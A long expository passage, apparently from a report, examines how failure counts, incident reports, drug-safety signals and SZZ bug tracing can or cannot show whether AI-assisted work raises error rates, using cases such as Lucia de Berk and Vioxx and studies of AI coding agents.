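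The system's record on past scandals is also weaker evidence than it seems. NHS England reports that the system would have signalled at East Kent, Shrewsbury and Telford, Leeds and Nottingham, which all later had serious incidents. But a chart that signals about every 20 months at an ordinary unit would have signalled at almost any unit over several years. At East Kent, a signal ran from early 2016, well before the death in November 2017 that raised concerns, but the chart had also crossed the threshold in 2011. The chair of the group that developed the system told the Thirlwall Inquiry that, in testing, it also signalled at some hospital trusts without known problems.

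The low threshold is still reasonable. A safety check is a small burden compared with a baby's death, as long as everyone treats a signal as a reason to investigate and not as a finding.

### Lucia de Berk

In the Netherlands, a statistic of this kind was treated as evidence of guilt against Lucia de Berk, a nurse who had been present at several deaths and emergencies. At her first trial Henk Elffers, a law psychologist acting as the court's statistician, put the probability of her being present at so many incidents by chance at 1 in 342 million. The court convicted her in 2003 of four murders and three attempted murders, and an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven the next year. She was acquitted at a retrial in 2010.

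Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, reworked the calculation from the same data:

| | Children's hospital | Second hospital, ward 41 | Second hospital, ward 42 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 | 1,734 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 | 201 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 | 27 |
| Incidents on de Berk's shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 | 14 |

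De Berk worked 201 of the 1,734 shifts, so about three of the 27 incidents should have fallen on her shifts, but 14 did. Elffers had calculated a separate probability for each of the three wards and wrongly multiplied them together. A nurse with an average record might have a probability of about one half on every ward, and by this method her odds would be one in a million after 20 wards. Pooling the wards instead gives 1 in 3.8 million for de Berk.

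That is still tiny, but it assumes that every nurse has the same chance of an incident on every shift. Gill and colleagues let the rate vary from nurse to nurse, since it is nurses who decide when to call a doctor and some call sooner than others. The probability of 14 or more incidents, when 3.13 are expected, then becomes:

(3.13 ÷ 4.13)¹⁴ ≈ 0.021, or 1 in 49

They call the variation they assumed "modest", but it is larger than that word suggests. In their model, if two nurses are picked at random, there is a two-in-three chance that one has at least double the other's rate. They had no data on how much nurses really differ, so 1 in 49 is not a reliable figure either. The calculation does show that an unchecked assumption about overdispersion can change the answer by a factor of nearly 80,000, in a case where a prison sentence depended on it.

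No model could have corrected the data, though, because the count that seemed to prove de Berk's guilt depended partly on people already believing she was guilty. Investigators relied heavily on the memories of staff who knew she was the suspect. They counted incidents on her shifts and discarded others that happened on colleagues' shifts, according to *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007). *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) adds that several medical experts explicitly gave her presence as their reason for classing certain incidents as suspicious.

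If reviewers who distrust AI know that it helped with a change, they may record a minor fault as a failure when they would have let it pass in a colleague's work. No chart can correct the inflated count afterwards, so reviewers should decide whether something counts as a failure before they look up whether AI was involved.

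## Near-miss and adverse-event reports in medicine

Control charts need counts of failures, and many of a hospital's counts come from reports that staff file voluntarily. A nurse who notices a wrong dose may file a report or may just correct the dose. These reports are good for finding hazards that nobody had thought of, but much worse for showing that a familiar error has become more common, which is what a rise caused by AI would look like.

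### From event to analysis

Medicine borrowed near-miss reporting from aviation. On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

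The US aviation regulator, the FAA, responded by paying NASA to run a reporting scheme, so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976 and has received more than 2.3 million reports. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to each one. Two analysts read it within five working days. They group reports about the same event and may phone the reporter for details. Then they remove everything that could identify the reporter, and NASA destroys the original. If the report describes a continuing hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. A reporter who files within ten days usually escapes a penalty for an unintentional violation.

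The history *The Moment of Patient Safety* recounts how several aviation techniques, including confidential reporting, inspired British health policy around 2000. England now has a national system called Learn from Patient Safety Events. A nurse who finds that a patient has received double the prescribed dose records the error in the hospital's own software, describes what happened and grades the harm. The software passes the record to the national system, usually on the same day.

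England's national system for recording patient safety events receives more than 2.5 million reports a year, and clinicians review about 32,000 of them, according to NHS England's *Learn from patient safety events (LFPSE) service*. National staff do not investigate individual reports, according to NHS England's *Record a patient safety event*. NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance* explains that the clinicians look mainly at deaths and severe harm, along with some other categories such as reports from patients. If a record points to a new or under-recognised risk, they search for similar cases, including near misses, and may issue a national alert. They leave common, well-known problems to long-term improvement programmes.

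Double doses are a well-known problem, so if AI-drafted prescriptions made them a fifth more common, the extra reports would look like all the others. Few would reach a national reviewer, because most incidents do little damage. In the first three months of 2026, 94.2% of incidents with a harm grade involved low or no physical harm, according to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026).

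This is a reasonable way to run a system meant for finding new hazards. The FAA similarly considers the aviation reports potentially very effective for identifying hazards but generally unsuitable for determining trends.

### More danger or more reporting

The number of reports depends on how many errors people notice and what share of those they report. Suppose reviewers at the company in the running example catch 200 errors a week before release and report 10% of them, producing 20 reports. If AI raises the number of caught errors to 240, there will be 24 reports. There will also be 24 if caught errors stay at 200 and the reviewers start reporting 12% of them. If caught errors rise to 240 but the reviewers, now busier, report only 8.3% of them, there will still be about 20 reports.

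AI could raise or lower the share of incidents that get reported. Engineers may report a tool's mistakes more readily than a colleague's, since nobody gets into trouble. Or they may ask the tool to try again and not think of the mistake as an incident.

Across English acute hospital trusts in early 2026, reporting rates ranged from 9 to 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. One trust is unlikely to make fourteen times as many errors as another. NHS England warns that a high rate may reflect openness and a low one under-recording, and that the yearly growth in reports does not necessarily mean care is getting less safe. This caution is justified, but if officials attribute every rise to better reporting, they will never detect a real decline in safety from these figures.

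Changing the reporting form can also have a large effect. England replaced its old national system between 2021 and 2024, and NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares the monthly averages.

| Physical harm | Old system, monthly | New system, monthly | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3.4% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +29.9% |
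| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89.3% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +86.9% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128.0% |

NHS England thinks a real increase in harm is unlikely. It suggests that staff may be grading harm less accurately in an unfamiliar system, that hospitals no longer check the grades before uploading records, and that they may be giving lower priority to incidents with little or no harm. Greater openness doesn't explain the pattern well, because it should mostly add minor incidents, which people are most likely to leave out. A hospital that introduced an AI tool in the same month as the new form could have seen its recorded severe harm nearly double, regardless of the tool's effect.

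The number of reports also depends on how much activity there is to report on. Reports to the aviation scheme fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic (from 107,879 to 65,656).

Beecham, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the report*, asked 14 clinicians at an English maternity unit what kept them from reporting. The clinicians mentioned complicated forms, a lack of feedback and worries about how others would react. The main gaps in reporting were near misses and the conduct of colleagues. The aviation scheme avoids some of these problems because it is independent, whereas a hospital's form goes first to the reporter's employer.

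*The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* gives two premises for incident reporting. The first is that many near misses precede a serious event and share its causes. The second is that witnesses know details that people would otherwise soon forget. The first seems less certain, because evidence from mines and airlines is mixed on whether minor events predict serious ones.

### What record reviews find

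An adverse event is harm to a patient that results from medical care and not just from the illness. To find out what share of these events staff report, researchers need another way of finding them. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared three methods on the same 795 patients, picked at random from October 2004 admissions to three large US hospitals with well-established safety programmes.

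The first method was each hospital's voluntary reporting system. The second, the government's Patient Safety Indicators, searches discharge codes automatically. In the third, the Global Trigger Tool, trained reviewers follow a structured process to search patients' records for triggers, such as an antidote, an abnormal test result or an order to stop a drug. When they find one, they check whether care harmed the patient, and a doctor confirms the answer.

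| Severity of harm | Record review | Discharge codes | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary, needing treatment | 204 | 23 | 0 |
| Temporary, with a longer hospital stay | 124 | 7 | 2 |
| Permanent | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Needing life-saving treatment | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Death | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

The paper's combined total of 393 is the sum of the three columns, so either no two methods found the same event or the total counts some events twice. Double counting seems more likely, at least for the deaths. Without it, care would have contributed to eight of the roughly nine deaths among the 795 patients. The main result holds either way. Staff had reported 4 of at least 354 adverse events, or about 1%, and none of the 14 in which a patient needed life-saving treatment.

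Other studies find a somewhat higher share. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a 2016 research review that put the share at about 4%. *Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital* (Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues, 2014) found 271 adverse events in 960 records from a Swedish university hospital from 2009 to 2012. Staff had reported 17 of them, or 6.3%.

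The Swedish hospital received 24,834 reports in those four years. If the sample was typical, the hospital's 128,100 comparable admissions included about 36,000 adverse events, and staff reported only about 2,300 of them. That would mean roughly nine in ten reports were about something else, such as near misses, risks or events that the reviewers would not have counted as harm.

Adverse-event reports can reveal a trend even when most events go unreported, as long as the reported share stays the same. If staff always reported 6% of adverse events, a rise of a fifth in events would produce a rise of a fifth in reports. But it is hard to check that the share has stayed the same. With 17 of 271 events reported, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 10%. An audit of this size is therefore too small to show whether a rise of a fifth in reports came from more harm or more reporting.

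Hospitals could instead chart the rate from record reviews, which don't depend on anyone's willingness to report. Rutberg and colleagues did this and saw no significant change over four years, despite several safety campaigns. But they reviewed only 240 records a year. The share of patients harmed was 20.5%, and detecting a fall of a fifth in that share would take about 1,400 records from before the change and 1,400 from after it. Two nurses each do a first reading of every record, and the method allows up to 20 minutes per reading, so each batch of 1,400 could take each nurse about 470 hours.

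The reviewers also need to stay the same, as they did in Sweden. Eggenschwiler, Rutjes and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in detected adverse events using trigger tools*, note that published rates vary widely, so comparing two hospitals' rates is a poor way to tell which is safer.

A software company could copy the method by taking a random sample of released changes and looking for defects that nobody had reported. As with incidents, the reviewers should not know which changes involved AI.

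### A framework for near-miss rates

Hospitals often discuss near misses as raw totals, which rise whenever there are more patients. *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* (As'ad, 2026) proposes a three-level framework for analyzing them. At the first level, a hospital divides its near misses by patient-days and plots the rate on a u-chart, with wider limits if the counts are overdispersed. At the second level, each department uses its own measure of exposure, such as doses for the pharmacy or specimens for the laboratory. At the third level, the hospital weights each near miss by the harm it could have done, tracks how many led to a lasting fix, and reads the results alongside harm rates and staff surveys.

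As'ad built this conceptual framework from published research and guidance, and no hospital has tested it. The paper illustrates it with an invented example in which a hospital records 10 near misses and 50 harmful incidents over 50,000 patient-days in one quarter. The near-miss rate is 0.2 per 1,000 patient-days. Five of the near misses are minor (1 point each), three are moderate (2 points each), one is major (3 points) and one is potentially catastrophic (5 points), so the severity index is 19.

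These numbers are too small to show much. With an average of 10 near misses a quarter, the upper limit of the u-chart is 19.5, so the rate would have to double before a typical quarter exceeded it. As'ad advises having at least several dozen near misses a quarter before using the third level. The severity index also has no denominator, so a hospital with twice as many patients would have an index of 38, which is the problem that the first level solves.

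The most useful part is a table of what different combinations of trends might mean, but it could mislead a hospital that has just adopted AI. According to the table, if near misses rise while harm stays flat or falls, this may mean that staff are catching and reporting more, and leaders should reinforce what they are doing. The same pattern would appear if an AI tool made more errors and staff were still catching them. That would be an early warning, because staff who have to catch more errors will probably miss more once they are tired or busy.

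A hospital could tell whether a rise in near-miss reports comes from more AI errors by auditing a fixed sample of the AI's drafts before anyone corrects them. If the share of drafts with errors is stable, the extra near misses probably come from better detection or reporting.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Drug regulators have the same problem on a larger scale. They receive spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send when they suspect a drug has caused harm. Regulators often don't know how many people took the drug, and they never know what share of the harm was reported. Disproportionality analysis needs neither number. It tests whether one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports on a product.

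The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Here it is for an imaginary AI prescribing tool:

| | Wrong-dose reports | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| This tool | 30 | 400 | 7.5% |
| Other tools | 600 | 20,000 | 3.0% |

ratio = (30 ÷ 400) ÷ (600 ÷ 20,000) = 2.5

The share of reports that involve wrong doses is 2.5 times as large for this tool as for others. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 3.6, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001 using British drug reports, treated a ratio as a signal if it was at least 2, was based on at least three reports and was statistically significant. Their rule produced 481 signals for 15 new drugs. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' illnesses, and 17% needed further investigation.

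A tool can have a ratio of 2.5, and so look dangerous, even if it gives wrong doses no more often than the others. Suppose doctors had used this tool 100,000 times and the others 2 million times. Both would then have 0.3 wrong-dose reports per 1,000 uses. The ratio would be high only because the tool had fewer reports of other kinds, with 3.7 per 1,000 uses against 9.7 for the others.

Publicity can also create a signal. If wrong doses made up 12 of the tool's 400 reports, the ratio would be 1. If a news story then doubled the number of wrong-dose reports, the ratio would rise to 1.9, even though the tool had not changed.

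The method can also miss real problems. If most of the other tools run on the same AI model and make the same mistakes, wrong doses will be common in both groups and the ratio will stay near 1. The ratio will also stay at 1 if a tool makes every kind of failure a fifth more common, because each kind's share of the reports stays the same. Disproportionality analysis therefore can't detect a general decline in quality, which is one of the more likely ways for AI to raise a failure rate.

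Even if wrong doses were the only problem to increase, a rise of a fifth would give a ratio of about 1.2, far below the usual threshold of 2. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a ratio of 1.2 from 1, a regulator would need around 11,000 reports on the tool to compare with the 20,000 on others. The method works best for events that are rare without the drug, so a handful of reports of an unusual liver failure can stand out, but a few extra heart attacks usually don't.

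### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx is the closest precedent for a rise in ordinary-looking failures. Merck sold it in the United States from 1999 to 2004, largely to people with arthritis. Many of them were at an age when heart attacks are common, so when a 68-year-old patient had a heart attack, the doctor had little reason to suspect the pill.

Spontaneous reports could not have settled whether Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks. In a later trial, patients taking a placebo had 0.78 heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events per 100 patients a year, and Vioxx roughly doubled that rate. At those rates, a million people taking Vioxx for a year would have about 15,000 events, including 7,800 that would have happened without the drug. If doctors reported 5% of the 15,000, regulators would receive 750 reports. They would receive the same number if the drug were harmless and doctors reported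 a little under 10% of the 7,800. Comparing reports for Vioxx with those for similar painkillers wouldn't have helped much, since several of those drugs also raise the risk of heart attacks.

The first strong evidence came from VIGOR, a trial that Merck ran to show that Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen, an older painkiller. In the trial, 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis took one drug or the other. The article published in 2000 reported 17 heart attacks in the Vioxx group and 4 in the naproxen group. It left out three more in the Vioxx group, where the full count was 20.

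Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it couldn't rule this out, but naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to explain the difference. *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni et al., 2004) combined the observational studies and estimated that naproxen prevents about one in seven. It also combined the results of all the Vioxx trials, adding them in the order they appeared. By the end of 2000, almost four years before Merck stopped selling the drug, the combined results showed that patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times the heart attack risk of those on placebo or other painkillers. There had been only 52 heart attacks in total, but chance was already an unlikely explanation.

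A second trial, APPROVe, ended the dispute. Merck was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, and this time it compared the drug with a placebo. Among 2,586 patients, 46 on Vioxx had a clotting event, against 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004.

Cohort studies, which follow large groups through their medical records, found a smaller difference. *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death* (Graham and colleagues, 2005) used the records of 1.4 million Californians who had taken painkillers of this type and had 8,143 serious coronary events among them. The odds of such an event were 59% higher for people on Vioxx than for people on its competitor Celebrex. At high doses of Vioxx, the odds were 3.6 times as high, but so few people took high doses that this figure is very uncertain. Graham and colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused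 between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

The California study was possible because the health system had recorded which drug each patient took, including patients who never had a heart attack. Incident reports don't contain that information, and neither do most companies' records of AI use.

In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein and colleagues (2007) tested whether the rise in heart attacks could be seen in total admissions to two Boston hospitals, without knowing who took which drug. The rate of heart-attack admissions went more than two standard deviations above its expected level in January 2000, eight months after Vioxx went on sale. It was 18.5% higher while both Vioxx and Celebrex were on the market, and the excess disappeared within a month of Vioxx's withdrawal.

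The timing is striking, but the rise looks too large for the drugs alone. If they doubled the risk, they could explain the whole rise only if the people taking them had already accounted for almost a fifth of all heart attacks. More sensitive blood tests for heart attacks were also coming into use around 2000, which would have increased diagnoses. The researchers also knew which drug and illness to look for, just as those who later charted the deaths of Harold Shipman's patients knew what to look for. A hospital that saw the same curve in 2000 would have had many other explanations to consider.

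### Reports on medical AI

Reports about AI in medicine have the same weaknesses as drug reports, and it is also often unclear whether the AI had anything to do with the event. In the United States, most of the evidence comes from MAUDE, a public Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of reports about medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

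Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, read 266 reports about devices that use machine learning. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, 16% of the reports described actual harm, 9% a disruption to care and 4% a near miss. Reports of harm outnumbered reports of near misses four to one, although near misses are almost certainly more common than harm. Lyell and colleagues traced 82% of the events to problems with the data going into the device, such as a poor-quality image. Such errors might also have happened with a conventional device.

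*Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examines more directly whether AI was involved, using 429 reports about devices that contain AI.

| Judgement | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Possibly related to the AI | 108 | 25% |
| Too little information to tell | 148 | 34% |
| Not related to the AI | 173 | 40% |

The reports showed at most that AI had possibly contributed to an event, and none contained enough information to isolate its contribution. More than a third contained too little information to judge even whether AI might have contributed. The 40% that had nothing to do with AI also matter, because counting every report about an AI device as an AI incident would wrongly include them.

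Sebin and Karaman Sebin reviewed the evidence up to 2026 and concluded that such reports still lack exposure figures and rarely separate problems caused by the AI from those caused by the hardware, data transfer, workflow or user. They cite a 2026 study in which 43 of 903 AI devices authorised by the FDA, or 4.8%, had been recalled. That percentage is a share of devices, not of uses, so a recalled device could have been used ten times or ten million times. In another 2026 study, 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received software updates, so a report that doesn't give the software version may describe a product that has since changed.

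Hospitals' own incident reports are no easier to use. England's form asks what was involved in an incident. Most people choose "none of the above", and the most common specific answers are medications, devices, and IT systems or software. If an AI tool drafted a note with the wrong dose, a nurse could reasonably choose any of those three. Several groups have proposed adding fields for recording AI's part in an incident. These would help, but a nurse can fill them in only if the AI's involvement is visible at the bedside.

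Reviewing a whole set of cases gives a much clearer picture, as it did in the US and Swedish hospitals. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, where a language model advised clinicians. Reviewers examined 1,469 patient visits and judged that the model had made an actively harmful recommendation in 115 of them (7.8%). In 67 cases, the recommendation ended up in the final notes. But the reviewers also found 118 visits (8.0%) in which an existing risk to the patient had been fully mitigated. An incident-reporting system would have no record of those visits because people don't report errors that didn't happen.

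The reviewers could count instances of harmful advice but could not measure its effect on patients, because that requires a comparison group. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients had one, and found no significant difference between the groups in how often treatment had failed after 14 days.

The trial also reported no serious adverse events that anyone judged to be related to the AI. This is less reassuring than the comparison between groups, because it depends on judging each event separately. Many doctors looking at a single heart attack in a patient on Vioxx would also have said the drug didn't cause it.

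## Tracing software defects back to the changes that caused them

Software engineers can often work out which change introduced a defect, because Git keeps every earlier version of every line. A company needs this to count each failure against the right change, since a defect that surfaces in June may come from a change made in March. Researchers automate the search with SZZ, an algorithm named after Jacek Śliwerski, Thomas Zimmermann and Andreas Zeller, who published it in 2005. Studies that use SZZ or simpler measures to compare AI's changes with human ones have mostly found AI's changes to be about as safe, or safer. But several features of these studies would make AI's changes look this safe even if they weren't.

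### How SZZ works

Suppose an online shop offers free delivery to anyone who spends at least $50. A developer wrote the code in January. In March an AI agent, while tidying up the names of price fields, made line 2 use the full price instead of the price after discounts. A customer who pays $45 for goods priced at $60 now gets free delivery. This is the code in June, just before the repair:

| Line | Code | Last changed |
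|---|---|---|
| 1 | `def delivery_fee(order):` | January, developer |
| 2 | `total = order.full_price` | March, AI agent |
| 3 | `if total >= 50:` | January, developer |
| 4 | `return 0` | January, developer |
| 5 | `return 5` | January, developer |

A developer then changes line 2 back, with the message "Fix free delivery on discounted orders". SZZ takes three steps:

1. It identifies the fix, usually by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" or "bug".
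2. It lists the lines that the fix deleted or altered, which here means line 2.
3. It runs `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, on the version just before the fix. For line 2, that is the March commit.

SZZ therefore labels the March commit as the bug-inducing change, which is correct.

### Where it goes wrong

The method fails if the fix only adds code. Suppose the January version had ignored the higher cost of delivery abroad. The fix would add a line for foreign addresses and change nothing else, so `git blame` would have no line to look up. The method can also fail if the fault is in a file that the fix didn't touch, such as the one that calculates `full_price`. *AGENTSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used about 2,100 fixes whose causes developers had identified. Of these fixes, 14.7% deleted or altered no lines, and 13.1% had a cause outside the history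 of the files they touched.

Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, leads SZZ to the wrong commit. If a developer had renamed `total` to `amount` in May, `git blame` would show the May commit for line 2. Tangled fixes, which combine a bug fix with unrelated changes, also produce false positives. If the June commit had also corrected a spelling mistake in an error message, SZZ would label the commit that added the message as having introduced a bug.

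Commit messages can also mislead. A keyword search for bug fixes could wrongly include "Fix indentation" and miss "Use discounted price for delivery", which repairs a bug without using any of the usual words. Khosravani and Mockus checked their keyword search on 288 commits. About 9% of the commits it picked out were not bug fixes, and it missed 18% of the actual bug fixes. Such errors can make AI's record look better than it is. Liu and colleagues describe a commit that Devin made to the web-scraping tool Firecrawl, with a message that began "fix:". The commit used a variable that didn't exist, so the program would crash whenever it reached that line, yet a keyword search would have counted the commit as a bug fix.

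Researchers have developed many variants of SZZ to deal with these problems. AG-SZZ ignores blank lines and comments, MA-SZZ ignores merges, and RA-SZZ tries to recognise refactoring, though only in Java. When several candidates remain, R-SZZ picks the most recent one. LLM4SZZ uses a language model to judge the candidates. None of these variants searches freely beyond what the fix changed, so they all do badly when the cause lies elsewhere.

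### An AI agent that traces bugs

Lyu and colleagues' AgentSZZ gives a language model five tools for searching a project's history and up to 15 steps to use them. The model normally starts with `git blame`. If the commit this finds only renamed or moved code, the model looks further back. If that fails, it can search the whole project for the name of a function or for the commit that first added a piece of text. Its instructions include checking whether the bug would exist without the suspected commit. In one case, AgentSZZ took ten steps to trace a bug fixed in a Linux storage driver to a rewrite of a shared library four years earlier.

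The table gives scores for the Linux kernel and five Apache Software Foundation projects. Precision is the share of flagged commits that had in fact caused the bug, and recall is the share of bug-inducing commits that were flagged.

| Method | Linux precision | Linux recall | Apache precision | Apache recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original SZZ | 45% | 58% | 25% | 44% |
| AG-SZZ | 45% | 55% | 33% | 31% |
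| R-SZZ | 58% | 45% | 50% | 29% |
| LLM4SZZ | 63% | 55% | 61% | 40% |
| AgentSZZ | 79% | 71% | 72% | 45% |

Recall is low on the Apache projects partly because bugs there often have more than one cause, and AgentSZZ tends to identify only one. On fixes that only added code, it found 64% of the causes, against 41% for LLM4SZZ. When the cause was in another file, it found 37%, against 14% for LLM4SZZ, so it still misses most of these. AgentSZZ ran on GPT-5-mini, a small 2025 model that kept the cost below one cent per fix, so a current model may well do better.

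The researchers also examined 50 of AgentSZZ's mistakes. In 35 of them, it had stopped at a plausible or related commit instead of going back to the one that introduced the bug. It had reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, so discarding its less confident answers would remove few errors. Stopping too early could make AI look worse than it is. Where AI's share of the work is growing, recent commits are more likely to be AI's, so some old human bugs would be blamed on AI.

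### What tracing errors do to a comparison

Tracing mistakes that affect AI-assisted and other changes equally hide a difference between them. Suppose the company in the running example traces its 44 failures a week, and that AI-assisted changes caused 24 of them. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that wrongly blamed changes are split evenly between the two kinds. The version of SZZ in PyDriller, a widely used research tool, had 39% precision and 67% recall in an earlier test.

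| Tracing method | AI-assisted changes accused | Other changes accused | Weeks to detect the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 2.4% | 2.0% | 21 |
| AgentSZZ, with its Linux scores | 2.1% | 1.8% | 38 |
| PyDriller's SZZ | 3.9% | 3.6% | 79 |

With PyDriller, more than half of the changes identified as causing a bug did not cause it, and AI-assisted changes seem only 7% more likely to cause a bug when the true figure is 20%. If the errors are split unevenly between AI-assisted and other changes, for example because AI does more of the refactoring, the comparison is biased and more data will not correct it.

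### Do AI's changes introduce more bugs?

Khosravani and Mockus, who identified AI commits in their census by the traces that coding agents leave, used a simplified version of SZZ. For each human bug fix, they checked whether an AI agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They divided the share of fixes where one had by AI's share of all commits in the project. A ratio of 1 means that AI commits come before human fixes as often as chance would predict.

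The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider. At 0.33, an agent that made 30% of a project's commits would have made the last commit before only about 10% of the human fixes. Taken at face value, these ratios would mean that AI commits are far less likely than human ones to need repair.

Evidence for the simplified method's accuracy is limited. On 357 pairs of fixes and files, it agreed with line-by-line SZZ 99% of the time about whether AI or a human had made the earlier change. But line-by-line SZZ attributed the change to AI in only about four of those pairs, so a method that labeled every change "human" would also have agreed 99% of the time. Also, between 15% and 46% of the later commits were missing from the archive, so the previous commit on record was often not the actual previous commit. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence on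 quality.

A ratio below 1 could also arise even if AI and human commits were equally good. A project might have 1,000 commits before it adopts AI and 1,000 after, 800 of them by AI, which makes AI's share of all commits 40%. If two in five human commits are bug fixes, humans make 400 fixes before adoption and 80 after. AI commits can't have come before any of the first 400. If they come before the other 80 in proportion to AI's share of commits after adoption, that makes 64 fixes out of 480, or 13%. Dividing by 40% gives a ratio of 0.33, the same as Claude Code's, although AI's commits in this example are no safer than human ones. This could affect the census if it counted each project's whole history, as its phrase "overall AI commit share" suggests.

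*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing changes from the same period. It covers 2,275 accepted pull requests by five coding agents and 2,275 by humans, all from Python projects with more than 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub. The researchers divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods and drew equal numbers of agent and human pull requests from each. They then used PyDriller's SZZ to identify which pull requests had introduced a bug.

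A smaller share of the agents' pull requests had done so in every quarter, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last (p = 0.021, against 0.56, 0.11 and 0.175 in the others). The four differences are stronger evidence together than any one of them alone, because they are all in the same direction. Combining the p-values by a standard method gives about 0.004, so chance is unlikely to explain the agents' better record. The paper understates this result when it concludes that the differences are mostly non-significant.

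The paper also calls the differences negligible in size, as measured by Cramér's V, which was at most 0.068. But when failures are rare, a difference that matters a great deal to a company can still count as negligible on this scale. In the running example, 200 extra failures a year would give a Cramér's V of 0.014.

The study compares only accepted work. In the wider dataset, maintainers had rejected 23% of the agents' pull requests, including 62% of Devin's, compared with about 15% of human ones. Accepted work is the right population for a company that cares about what it ships, but the results depend on the reviewers as well as the agents. If reviewers became less careful, the agents' record could get worse without any change in the agents.

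### How often people undo AI's changes

Counting reverts requires no tracing, since a revert normally names the change it undoes. The census covers three agents, while *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers five. It uses 37,623 pull requests from projects with more than 100 stars and follows each accepted one for 90 days.

| Agent | Study | Agent's changes reverted | Human changes reverted |
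|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Khosravani and Mockus | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Aider | Khosravani and Mockus | 0.17% | 0.90% |
| OpenHands | Khosravani and Mockus | 1.38% | 1.03% |
| Codex | Kraishan | 6.1% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | Kraishan | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Cursor | Kraishan | 11.4% | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | Kraishan | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| Devin | Kraishan | 14.5% | 11.5% |

In Kraishan's data, only Codex and Devin had revert rates significantly different from the human rate. They differed in opposite directions and were 8.4 percentage points apart. The pooled revert rate for all the agents' pull requests was about 7.7%, 3.8 points below the human rate, but three-quarters of those pull requests were Codex's. The simple average of the five agents' rates is 11.0%, almost the same as the human rate. A single figure for "AI code" therefore depends mostly on which agents people used, and a company's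 old figure may not hold after it changes supplier.

The two studies' rates differ by a factor of about ten, even for Claude Code. Kraishan took the file that each pull request changed most and searched the next 90 days of commits to it for messages that suggested a revert. The paper describes no check that the revert undid that pull request. A revert of someone else's change to the same file would also count, so the rate may partly measure how often the file is changed.

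The human pull requests used for comparison come from 810 projects that also had agent pull requests, but 71% of the agents' pull requests came from other projects. Part of the difference between Codex and humans may therefore come from people reverting changes more often in some projects than in others.

The same study counted later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most, as a sign of how much maintenance the code needed. The difference in these counts between Claude Code's pull requests and humans' was negligible. But the median Claude Code pull request was almost ten times as large (495 changed lines against 52), so its pull requests had far fewer later commits per 100 changed lines, with a median of 0.5 against 5.3 for humans.

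### Problems that automatic checks find

Some faults never lead to a fix or a revert. Researchers can look for these with static analysis, which checks code for known problems without running it. Liu and colleagues ran such checks on code before and after 302,579 commits by five AI assistants. The share of commits that introduced at least one issue ranged from 7.5% for GitHub Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini.

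These percentages are not failure rates, because 89.3% of the 484,366 issues were code smells, such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but may never break anything. About 0.5% of commits (1,650) had issues that could make a program misbehave, and 1.7% had possible security weaknesses. A hand check of 99 issues found 14 false alarms.

The study also has no human comparison group. Liu and colleagues reasonably left one out because commits without an AI mark may also be AI's work, but this means the study can't show whether AI's code has more issues than other code. It does show that AI's commits introduced more security and correctness issues than they removed, and roughly as many code smells as they removed.

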